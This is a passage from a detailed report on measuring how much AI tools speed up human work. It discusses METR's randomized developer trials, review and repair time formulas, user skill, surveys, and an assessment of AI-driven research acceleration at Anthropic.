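|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
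| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finishes a task 90 times as fast as a person, but by this calculation, using it makes the person only 12% faster. GPT-4o is even faster than GPT-5 but slows the person down. If GPT-5's work had always been good enough and experts had still spent 109 minutes checking it, they would have finished about 3.6 times as fast as without it. This limit applies to newer models too.

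Review time affects this result as much as quality does. Halving review time would raise GPT-5's one-try figure from 1.12 to about 1.32. If review time stayed the same, experts would have to prefer GPT-5's work about 52% of the time, instead of 39%, to produce the same gain.

One try saves time if q is greater than (w + r)/H, which here is about 28%, so o4-mini, at 29%, only just helps. The formula assumes that every attempt takes the same time and has the same chance of success, so the same threshold applies to trying again after a failure. Repeated tries therefore improve the result for GPT-5 and make it much worse for GPT-4o.

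The assumption of equal odds is doubtful. An agent may nearly always succeed on some tasks and never on others, as METR found with a GPT-5 agent. Retrying the tasks it can't do is then pointless, so a calculation based on the average success rate overstates the benefit of repeated tries. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. The formula ignores that an expert would probably improve the prompt after a failure and get quicker at reviewing.

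Several other assumptions probably make the models look less useful than they were. One is that the expert redoes the whole job after a failure, so f equals H. In METR's review of pull requests, repairs took only about half as long as doing the task by hand. Many of GPT-5's losing results also didn't need redoing. When other experts rated a sample of them, they most often judged the work acceptable but not as good as the human's. The formula also includes review of the model's work but not of a person's, although many companies check both.

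In the other direction, the calculation assumes that prompting takes no time, although somebody had to write the detailed task descriptions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A user can therefore reduce p only by accepting a lower q. The calculation is a reasonable guide to which quantities matter, but it has errors in both directions, and the result of a trial could easily have been 0.9 or 1.5 instead of 1.12.

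In METR's January note on the limits of time horizons, Thomas Kwa, the researcher who led that work, calls instead for values measured from the screen recordings or usage logs mentioned earlier. One set of recordings isn't enough, because the values change as agents improve. Kwa also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix. In the formula, q and f increase together, so part of the gain disappears.

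### Estimates from logs and merged code

METR (2026) tried to estimate time savings from the usage logs that Kwa's method would need. It collected 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts without AI. The ratio of this estimate to the time the person actually spent ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to about 13 for another.

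METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on the true speed-up, for several reasons. People used the agent where they expected it to help, so the transcripts leave out tasks where it wouldn't have helped. The staff were specialists who would have done their own work faster than a typical experienced engineer. When METR compared 34 of the language model's time estimates with human ones, the model's were usually longer. Staff also estimated smaller time savings for themselves than the ratios indicated.

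The biggest problem may be that people do different work when they have an agent. METR looked closely at eight pull requests by one employee, who wouldn't have done about half of that work without AI. A nice-to-have dashboard might take 10 hours by hand and one hour with an agent, but the employee hasn't saved 9 hours if they would never have built it without the agent.

METR's way of measuring human time introduces further errors. METR divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to the agent. This can miss the review time that matters in the formula, because if someone spent half an hour reading the agent's code without typing, most of that time would not be counted. It can also overcount, because a single short message counts as 10 full minutes. It isn't clear which error is larger.

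Even a correct speed-up ratio for coding doesn't apply to the whole job. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with the agent for four hours, four times as fast as before, and spends four hours in meetings. If the extra coding is worth having, the researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in 8, a speed-up of 2.5. If the job only required four hours of coding by hand and four hours of meetings, the coding now takes one hour and the day's work takes five, so the speed-up is 1.6.

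Estimates based on the amount of finished code have the same weakness. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how much engineering time OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. It calls the implied saving an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The calculation assumes that code is no wordier than it was before 2025 and that each line is worth as much. Others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusions. The firm data above are a reason for caution, since code grew much more than finished work did, although an AI company whose staff build agents may well do better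 than the average firm.

### A guess about much stronger agents

In a two-hour tabletop exercise described by Kwa, three METR researchers played through two working days as if they had agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best agents at the time, in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Most participants guessed that they would get 3 to 5 times as much done as with the February agents.

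The pretend agents had about 17 times the time horizon. If that makes people three times as fast, and the relationship follows a power law, then

$$\text{speed-up} \propto (\text{time horizon})^{0.39}$$

because 17 to the power 0.39 is about 3. On this formula, the time horizon would have to grow almost sixfold to make people twice as fast.

The exponent is a guess, because nobody did any of the work. Kwa warns that the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would finish. The exponent also rests on a single comparison and uses 3, the lowest number in the guessed range. Using 5 instead would give an exponent of about 0.57, and people would then become twice as fast with only 3.4 times the time horizon. The exercise doesn't show that the relationship is a power law.

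The players' descriptions of their imaginary days are more useful. They ran out of time to supervise agents long before they ran out of agents. On tasks near the limit of the agents' abilities, the players expected to spend all their time checking the work, and on easier tasks, all their time understanding the results. Kwa sketches a future project that would last about 42 days and include only about 8 hours of work by agents. People, experiments and outside reviewers would take up the rest, so even infinitely fast agents would shorten the project by less than 1%. This is the same ceiling, H/(p + w + r), applied to a whole project instead of one task.

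### Missed errors, parallel work and quality

The formula is accurate only if review catches every fault, because T leaves out the damage that missed faults cause later. Cutting review to zero also always makes T smaller, so careless review produces a better result. A fairer version would add the chance of missing a fault, multiplied by the damage it would cause.

How much a missed mistake matters depends on the work. In the OpenAI study, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which is at most about 2% of all its results. By the one-try calculation, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic results, each missed one would have to do harm worth at least 400 hours of work to cancel the saving. A bad slide deck won't do that much harm, but a wrong diagnosis or a leak of customer data could.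 Patwardhan and colleagues say their calculation leaves out such harm.

Working on several things at once has the opposite effect and can make a trial's result too pessimistic. In the first table's case with 50 minutes of overhead, the developer is slower with the agent than without it. Suppose 25 of those minutes are waiting. If the developer does nothing else while waiting, the task takes 92 minutes of their time. If they do something equally useful, it takes 67 minutes, which is 14% less than doing it by hand.

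Whether people could do other work while waiting for the AI probably mattered little with the tools in METR's early-2025 trial, where waiting took only about 4% of the time. It matters much more with agents that can work alone for hours. In the transcript study, the METR staff member with the highest time savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one at a time. This doesn't prove that running more agents caused the savings, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable. METR still thinks its trial may have understated what AI can do, because developers worked on one task at a time.

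Parallel work also makes time harder to measure. In its later trial, METR found that developers had trouble reporting how long a task took if they did other things while the agent ran. An hour with three agents running could count as one hour per task or 20 minutes per task, and whether AI appears to help can depend on which is used. Switching between tasks also takes effort, which the formula doesn't include.

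H and T are comparable only if the work is equally good in both cases. A developer with AI might write more tests than they would have by hand, which makes T longer and the software better. Or they might accept clumsy code that they would never have written themselves, which makes T shorter and the software worse. METR's early-2025 trial limited this problem because the projects had strict reviewers, and pull requests looked similar in quality with and without AI. In the later trial, quality differed between the two groups, so the difference in time alone does not measure productivity.

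## How much depends on the user's experience with the tool?

People who know an AI tool well can spend less time prompting it and get better drafts, so the same agent may help one person and slow another down. A trial's result depends on the user's skill with the tool and knowledge of the task, as well as the model's capability.

### Skill, knowledge and competence

Suppose an agent fixes a certain kind of bug nine times in ten if the prompt names the right files, and four times in ten if it doesn't. Three people use it, with these made-up times in minutes:

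| User | Overhead | Expected repairs | Total with AI | By hand | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the tool and the code | 40 | 24 | 64 | 60 | 7% more |
| Skilled with the tool, new to the code | 20 | 3 | 23 | 60 | 62% less |
| Skilled with the tool, maintains the code | 15 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 20% less |

A trial of people like the user in the top row would find a slowdown. Anyone who took that result as a test of the agent would conclude the agent was bad at the job, although it succeeds 90% of the time with a good prompt. The maintainer writes equally good prompts but saves only 4 minutes, because the job was quick to begin with.

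People who know the task well also review and repair the AI's work faster, so in principle their knowledge could raise or lower the gain from AI. In practice it mostly seems to lower the gain, as in METR's trial. *Echoes of AI* (2025) cites a six-week experiment with about 100 people at ANZ Bank. Those with an AI assistant finished Python exercises 42.3% faster, and those weaker at Python gained most.

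A more competent model would help all three users. It might also make skill with the tool less important, for example if the agent could find the right files by itself.

### Were METR's developers too new to Cursor?

Nearly all of the 16 developers in METR's early-2025 trial had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, most of them for tens to hundreds of hours. But only 44% had used Cursor before, the code editor that most of them worked with in the trial. The software engineer Simon Willison, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer, suspected that the trial mainly showed how much developers have to learn, and that they get slower while learning it. Other critics added that chatting with a model and directing an agent inside an editor are different skills, so hours spent on one may not help much with the other.

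Becker and colleagues tried to make sure everyone knew the basics. In a half-hour call, each developer had to get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, accept the change and then undo it. METR later emailed tips to developers whose recordings showed easy ways to improve, such as pointing the agent to the relevant files. The researchers thought the developers' skill with Cursor was about equal to their own.

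Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks, to allow for learning, made no clear difference to the slowdown, and neither did up to about 50 hours of experience with Cursor.

Nate Rush, replying to Willison on behalf of Becker and colleagues, pointed out that some earlier trials had found gains among people who had no more experience with their tools than METR's developers had, so a steep learning curve doesn't explain why METR's result was different. The expert forecasters had also known how experienced the developers were, and still expected a large speedup. Rush agreed that some skills might only come after hundreds of hours of use, which the trial couldn't test. Willison accepted that no single cause was likely to explain the slowdown, but said the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects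 stood out most.

METR's trial was too small to show whether experience with Cursor affected the slowdown. The confidence interval for the overall slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. If half the tasks came from experienced Cursor users and half from newcomers, the estimate for each group would be less precise, and the difference between the two would have about twice the margin of error of the overall result. Even if both groups had a measured slowdown of 19%, the true figures could be 2% for the experienced users and 39% for the newcomers. To compare the groups as precisely as it measured the overall effect, METR would have needed about four times as many tasks, or nearly 1,000.

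The test for learning during the trial is even weaker. METR's counts of tasks per developer imply that excluding each developer's first eight AI tasks leaves only 29 of the 136, from just nine people.

The data are evidence against modest experience having a very large effect. If having used Cursor before had halved completion times, METR would probably have noticed. The data are also evidence against a learning curve that is steep from the start, since people should then have improved over their first 50 hours. They provide little evidence about a curve that stays flat for 50 hours and rises later.

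Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was about 25% faster with AI. Critics emphasized this result. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. This developer was slower with AI, and including them brings the estimated speedup for the group with more than 50 hours to roughly zero. Because a single correction removed the apparent effect, the trial provides almost no evidence about long experience.

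The Pragmatic Engineer attributes a 38% speedup to the participant with 50 hours of Cursor experience, but this looks like a mix-up. The Decoder gives that figure for Quentin Anthony, one of four participants who got faster. In a podcast interview, Engineering Enablement's *Unpacking METR's findings*, Anthony reports not using Cursor, preferring a plain chat program that showed exactly what text the model was getting.

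Anthony, who has used language models heavily since 2021 or 2022, attributes the speedup to noticing early on that models were often a waste of time for some kinds of work, and using them less for those. Other habits described in the interview include giving up on a model after 10 or 15 minutes without progress, restarting long chats before the model's answers get muddled, and blocking social media.

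Judging when to use AI is an important skill in a trial where people are free to ignore it. The critics are right to the extent that poor judgement about this is a lack of skill. But practice at prompting may not improve that judgement, and the developers would have found it hard to learn from experience because they mistakenly believed AI was saving them time.

One fast developer doesn't prove much either. The only participant on Anthony's project has five tasks with AI and five without in METR's records. If those times varied as much as the others in the trial, the 95% interval for AI's effect would run from about 71% less time to 33% more.

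### What participants made of the result

Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser. Denicola did 19 tasks for the trial, nine of them with AI, on weekends in March and April 2025. Google, Denicola's employer, didn't allow most outside AI coding tools at work, so Denicola had little experience with coding agents and was the sort of participant the critics had in mind.

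Denicola nevertheless doubts that inexperience explains much of the slowdown, and thinks an agent in an editor isn't hard to learn and METR's short training was enough. The agents were more often the problem. They didn't follow the project's style, even with plenty of examples in neighbouring folders. When Denicola asked them to implement web standards, they tended to write from memory instead of following the text, and one model kept adding a constant that the standard didn't contain.

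Practice helped within a task. After Denicola had improved a prompt for writing tests over several rounds, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row. Then it would go wrong in some strange way, and Denicola would have to start a new session with the same prompt.

Denicola also didn't write standing instructions for the agent or build custom tools for it, judging that this wouldn't be worth the time for nine tasks. That was probably right, since five hours of setup would add 33 minutes to each of nine tasks but only a minute and a half to each of 200. A short trial can therefore understate what a tool is worth to someone who uses it every day, even if the participants make sensible choices. Denicola expects regular use at work to make the setup worthwhile, and thinks running many agents in parallel is more promising than working with one at a time.

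Ruben Bloom, who works on the software behind a web forum, described more ordinary ways of losing time. Before the trial, Bloom would often look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it finished. Bloom was more careful during the trial, and only later discovered that Cursor could ring a bell when the agent was done. Bloom had also put off writing stored instructions that would have stopped the model from repeatedly breaking the same code conventions. Both problems are easy to fix and have little to do with how good the model is.

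Bloom found a slowdown in early 2025 believable but thought models had improved so much by that summer that people should soon stop citing the result. METR's estimate for Bloom alone ranged from 40% faster to 200% slower, so the trial is weak evidence about any one person.

These recollections come from people whose group misjudged its own speed, so they are decent evidence of how the two worked but weaker evidence of what caused the slowdown. Still, they suggest that experience includes setting up the tool, staying focused and knowing when to stop, as well as knowing how to operate it, which is mainly what METR's training covered.

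### Measured learning curves

Usage data give a better idea of how people improve over months. Anthropic (2026) used conversations from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for its Claude chatbot at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about 3 points among people asking for help with the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

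The data can't show that practice caused the difference. Early adopters may have been better at using the tool from the start, and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and experienced users might write clearer requests that make success easier for a model to recognize.

Even if practice explains the whole 4-point difference in success, the effect is small. If that difference meant 4 percentage points more usable drafts, and each failed draft took 42 minutes to repair, as METR estimated for its agent's pull requests, the experienced user would save less than 2 minutes per task. Most of the benefit of experience would have to come from other sources, such as quicker prompting or better choices of which tasks to hand over.

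*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial that separates skill with the tool from knowledge of the task more cleanly. This is the Anthropic trial mentioned earlier, published in January 2026, which tested 52 developers on Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. They already had experience with AI assistants, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, so they were new to the task but not to this kind of tool. If unfamiliar work were enough for AI to help, they should have been much faster with it.

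In Shen and Tamkin's study, participants who used AI weren't significantly faster on average. Those who handed over the coding completely were somewhat faster, but they learned less about the library. Participants chose their own way of working, so part of that gain may come from differences between the people.

The students in the trial by Chen and colleagues were new to coding agents but still did far better with one than with Copilot. The agent set up the software needed to run the code, which one student said took about 8 minutes with Copilot. Another likely reason they did better is that they could mostly copy the researchers' task description into the chat. Prompting skill matters less when somebody else has already written a clear description. METR's developers, by contrast, had to supply what they knew about their projects themselves.

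### Elicitation as the evaluator's skill

In an autonomous evaluation, the researchers' elicitation affects the score much as a user's skill affects the result of a trial.

*Group of Skills* (2026) found that the way instructions are supplied can change the same model's score by nearly 16 points. It tested GPT-5.4 as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The agent scored 52.8% without extra help. With a whole library of "skills", which are written instructions for particular kinds of work, it scored 44.9% and used more than 12 times as many tokens. When the researchers used a program to select relevant skills and group them, it scored 60.7%. Adding more instructions can therefore make results worse, and users who write very long prompts may also find this.

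Stronger models may need less guidance in the prompt. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) describes a method for hiding unhelpful skills from an agent on each task. All seven models it tested improved on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit on another benchmark, τ-bench, and the paper concludes that adding skills to the prompt helps less as models improve. If the same is true of users' prompts, the difference between novices and experts could shrink. It could also grow, since directing several agents at once is harder than writing one good prompt.

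The number of attempts an agent is allowed also matters. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a checker always recognizes a correct result. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. In practice, the gain is smaller because attempts tend to fail on the same tasks and checkers make mistakes.

Becker and colleagues note that METR's developers usually generated only a few thousand tokens when using Cursor, and that running many attempts and having another model choose the best might have made the AI more reliable. But earlier trials that found a speedup also used few tokens, so a low token budget can't explain why METR's result differed.

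### Average users, expert users and best elicitation

A company about to give its staff a new tool needs to know how average users will do with it, bad habits included. Trials of people doing their normal work measure this for the people they recruit. METR's trial measured it for maintainers of large projects who had moderate experience with AI, though most had little with Cursor. It's a fair result for that group, even if more practice would change how they perform.

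Somebody planning two years ahead will care more about expert users, since today's novices will have had time to learn. None of the trials described here shows clearly how much experience with the tool matters. Anthony's result and Anthropic's usage data suggest that experts do better, but neither shows how much of the difference comes from practice.

Someone deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous needs to know what it can do with the best elicitation, because a determined attacker may put in more effort than an ordinary user. An autonomous evaluation with careful elicitation comes closest to measuring this, but its score is only a lower bound on what the model could do on the same tasks, since somebody may find a better setup later. A trial of average users can't provide an upper bound either, because they may never find out what the model does well.

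Researchers could measure the value of expertise by randomly assigning some participants to long training and then randomizing access to AI within both groups. Recruiting people who are already experts would be cheaper, but as Rush noted in the reply to Willison, people who rely on AI for years may get worse at working without it. Suppose a developer takes 45 minutes with AI, and their time without it rises from 60 minutes to 75 because they are out of practice. The measured time saving rises from 25% to 40%, although the developer is no faster with AI than before.

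## Why is a comparison group without AI now hard to keep?

Many developers now rely on AI so heavily that they no longer want to work without it, even for pay. A trial like METR's needs them to work without it on about half their tasks. METR ran into this problem when it repeated its early-2025 trial with newer tools.

### METR's late-2025 trial

METR (2026) began the second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits' projects were more varied than those in the first trial, and some were small or recently started. METR again randomized each task the developers submitted.

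Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result would have firmly established a speedup even if the trial had gone perfectly. People cited the 18% figure anyway, so Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR never presented it as a reliable finding.

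METR thinks AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before. But it bases this view on conversations with participants, and calls the trial's data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

### Which way each bias pushes

Some developers turned METR down because they would have had to do half their work without AI. These developers probably expect AI to help them the most. If they are right, leaving them out makes AI look less useful than it is. They could be wrong, since developers in the first trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

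Others took part but held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The share of tasks they withheld is unknown, though METR thinks it was a minority. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

A few tasks like that can change the result. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours with or without AI, and one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 47%. If the developer withholds the last task, the trial will show no effect. Assigning tasks by coin toss still gives a fair comparison for the nine submitted tasks, but those nine don't represent the developer's work.

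Unfinished tasks are a more serious problem, because they bias the comparison after tasks have been randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of those tasks. If developers mostly gave up on tasks that were taking a long time by hand, the tasks they finished make working without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the benefit of AI. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts removes only part of this bias, because a task can turn out much harder than forecast.

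METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more likely to refuse or to withhold tasks, though METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. The pay cut also makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two trials to better AI. Paying more would help, but the cost of a comparison group rises as AI improves. At $50 an hour, a task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI costs $1,000 in the group without AI and $100 in the group with it.

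Running several agents at once made the time records unreliable. AI looks slower than it is if people count all the time until the agent finishes, and faster if they subtract too much of that time.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. That seems right, because refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished tasks probably all lower the estimates. But the true benefit could be smaller, because the time records are unreliable and the confidence intervals include a small slowdown.

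### A reanalysis of the data

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to check how much the benefit of AI varied. It estimated a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

This fits METR's suspicion, since people presumably withheld tasks where they expected large savings. But the evidence is weak, because TFD tried several ways of splitting the tasks, picked a cutoff that gave a bigger difference, and didn't calculate the uncertainty. The gap between 5% and 12% could easily be chance.

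TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, and the largest was a 25% speedup. To gauge how the missing data might affect the result, TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable in the sample. This gave a speedup of about 20%, which TFD says isn't a best guess. The developer with the largest estimated speedup accounts for half the weight in that figure.

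The true figure could also be higher than 20%. The calculation assumes that the time savings on missing tasks were similar to the larger savings in the data, but a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20 saves 90% of the time, far above that range. Reanalyzing the data can't determine how much time AI would have saved on tasks that nobody submitted.

### People with AI choose different tasks

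Even if every developer cooperated fully, researchers would still have to decide which tasks to time, because people do different work once they have AI, which economists call substitution.

METR distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares how long a person's pre-AI workload takes without AI and with it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the workload the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value compares the value of the person's output with AI and without it. All three are ratios. For the first two, an uplift of 33% means the work takes 33% longer without AI, or 25% less time with it.

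METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an 8-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still spends half the day on each, they now write four documents and eight pull requests.

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} = \frac{4 + 4}{4 + 2} = \frac{8}{6} = 1.33$$

$$\text{uplift on new tasks} = \frac{4 + 8}{4 + 4} = \frac{12}{8} = 1.50$$

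The uplift is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. The uplift in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

The same ordering holds more generally:

$$\text{uplift on old tasks} \le \text{uplift in value} \le \text{uplift on new tasks}$$

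Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift* under some simplifying assumptions. They assume that the person knows how long each task takes and divides a fixed number of hours to produce the most value. They also assume that AI makes no task slower and that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value.

The engineer's numbers illustrate the proof. With AI, the old workload takes only 6 hours, so the engineer could do 1.33 times as much of everything in an 8-hour day, for 1.33 times the value. The engineer chooses the best workload available, so the real gain is at least 1.33. Without AI, the new workload would take 12 hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in a day, for two thirds of its value. The engineer chose the old workload instead, so the old workload must have been worth at least that much, and the gain is at most 1.5.

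The three measures can differ by much more. In METR's extreme case, a pull request takes 5 hours without AI and 1 hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Under the same formula for value, the engineer goes from 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to 4 of each.

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
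| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

If people use AI for tasks they would never have done by hand, uplift on those tasks can overstate the gain in value by any amount. METR calls them "Cadillac tasks", and the nice-to-have dashboard described earlier would be one. Cunningham and Whitfill give another example, the personal apps that one of them started building only once Claude Code could produce a working app in one go. They think such tasks may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

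The inequality can fail in real life. People divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also use AI on a task to learn the tool, even when it slows them down. If such mistakes or learning are common enough, the uplift on new tasks could be lower than on old ones.

A trial that lets developers submit their own tasks doesn't quite measure any of the three. METR suspects that the tasks in its trials fell somewhere between old and new. This is plausible because developers chose them before knowing whether they could use AI.

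### Asking people how much AI helps

Since value is what most people care about, METR asked about it directly. Its May 2026 survey covers 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, who answered between February and April. METR asked them how long it would have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them.

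On the three questions about value, respondents' median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value as without AI. The median estimate for speed was 3 times. METR had predicted that the figure for speed would be higher, as substitution would make it. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated that their uplift had been 1.3 times a year earlier, in March 2025, and forecast that it would be 2.5 times in March 2027.

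There is good reason to think these numbers are too high. In March 2025, METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown among developers who believed AI was helping them. But the survey respondents were mostly different people doing different work, so the 1.3 figure isn't necessarily wrong.

METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work.

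METR also looked closely at seven people who gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results in two cases, and was confident that both people were exaggerating. In a third case, agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed more output rather than 10 times the value.

The sample is another weakness, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer. METR removed 10 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers and found the rest fairly consistent, but people can consistently misjudge their own productivity.

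The survey is still useful for tracking whether people's impressions change. METR suggests also surveying managers, and taking AI away from some respondents for a month to learn what access is worth to them. Removing access would bring back a small comparison group, but with the same difficulty of getting people to agree to work without AI.

### Trials that avoid the problem

A trial can give everybody AI and randomly assign which model each person uses. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people should refuse to take part. The Indian field experiment described earlier also randomly assigns the model, but it has a group without AI as well. That is easier to ask of people in a short trial with set tasks.

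A trial that compares AI systems with each other, such as the trial of a coding agent against Copilot, doesn't measure the total effect of AI. Researchers could estimate that effect by linking several trials, each comparing one model with the next, but the errors build up. If each of four comparisons has a margin of error of 10%, the combined estimate has a margin of about 20%. The first trial in the chain must also include people working without AI.

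Giving everyone the same task stops developers from holding back work they'd hate to do without AI, and from substituting one task for another. METR lists this among its options and has since piloted it. But an invented task can make AI look better than it is, as in the early trials with toy programs. A fixed task also can't show how AI changes what people choose to work on, and participants can still quit when they find out they won't get AI.

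METR considered randomizing whole developers, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But even fewer people would agree to take part if they might have to go without AI for the whole study. The estimate would also be less precise, because differences between people would no longer cancel out and METR's 57 developers would be split into groups of 28 and 29.

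Shorter trials with higher pay would keep more people in the no-AI group. But a trial lasting a day or two can't include long projects or show what happens as people get used to a tool.

Researchers can also look for AI's effects in public records, without recruiting participants. According to METR's *Notes*, METR researchers have looked at discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms over time for signs that language models sped them up. These records cover real results, but nobody knows how many discoveries people would have made without AI.

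### Records and interviews at Anthropic

AI companies have the best records of how AI affects research, and some of them survey their staff, but those surveys have been weak evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was little help in judging the level of risk, because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommended that an outside group survey or interview the staff instead.

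METR did something close to this from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when its staff worked at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal records. The records covered benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

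Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

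The comparison group here is Anthropic's own past. Nobody has to give up AI, but the comparison isn't randomized, so anything else that changed at the company could have caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Hiring is harder to rule out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher called hiring probably the biggest factor. Progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look bigger. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

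The figure of 2 also differs from the uplift of one person. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the two numbers are compatible. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment.

The argument is that training compute didn't speed up, so to double overall progress, improvements in algorithms had to come 2 to 3 times as fast. These improvements depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour gets a boost from AI, then

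$$\text{labour uplift} = (\text{speed-up in algorithms})^2$$

which is between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the exponent would be 1.5 and the range would be about 3 to 5. The agreement with the polls is also weak support for the result. The polls were about speed, which substitution inflates. One researcher told METR that people now try many experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

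Inside access gave METR evidence that outsiders lacked. In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

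Under the terms of this access, readers can't check most of the argument. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR could disclose where redactions affected its conclusions, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team with the same access might have reached a different number. Anyone can download and reanalyse the data from METR's flawed trial, as TFD did, but that isn't possible for this assessment.

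## What do tests of agents working alone count and leave out?

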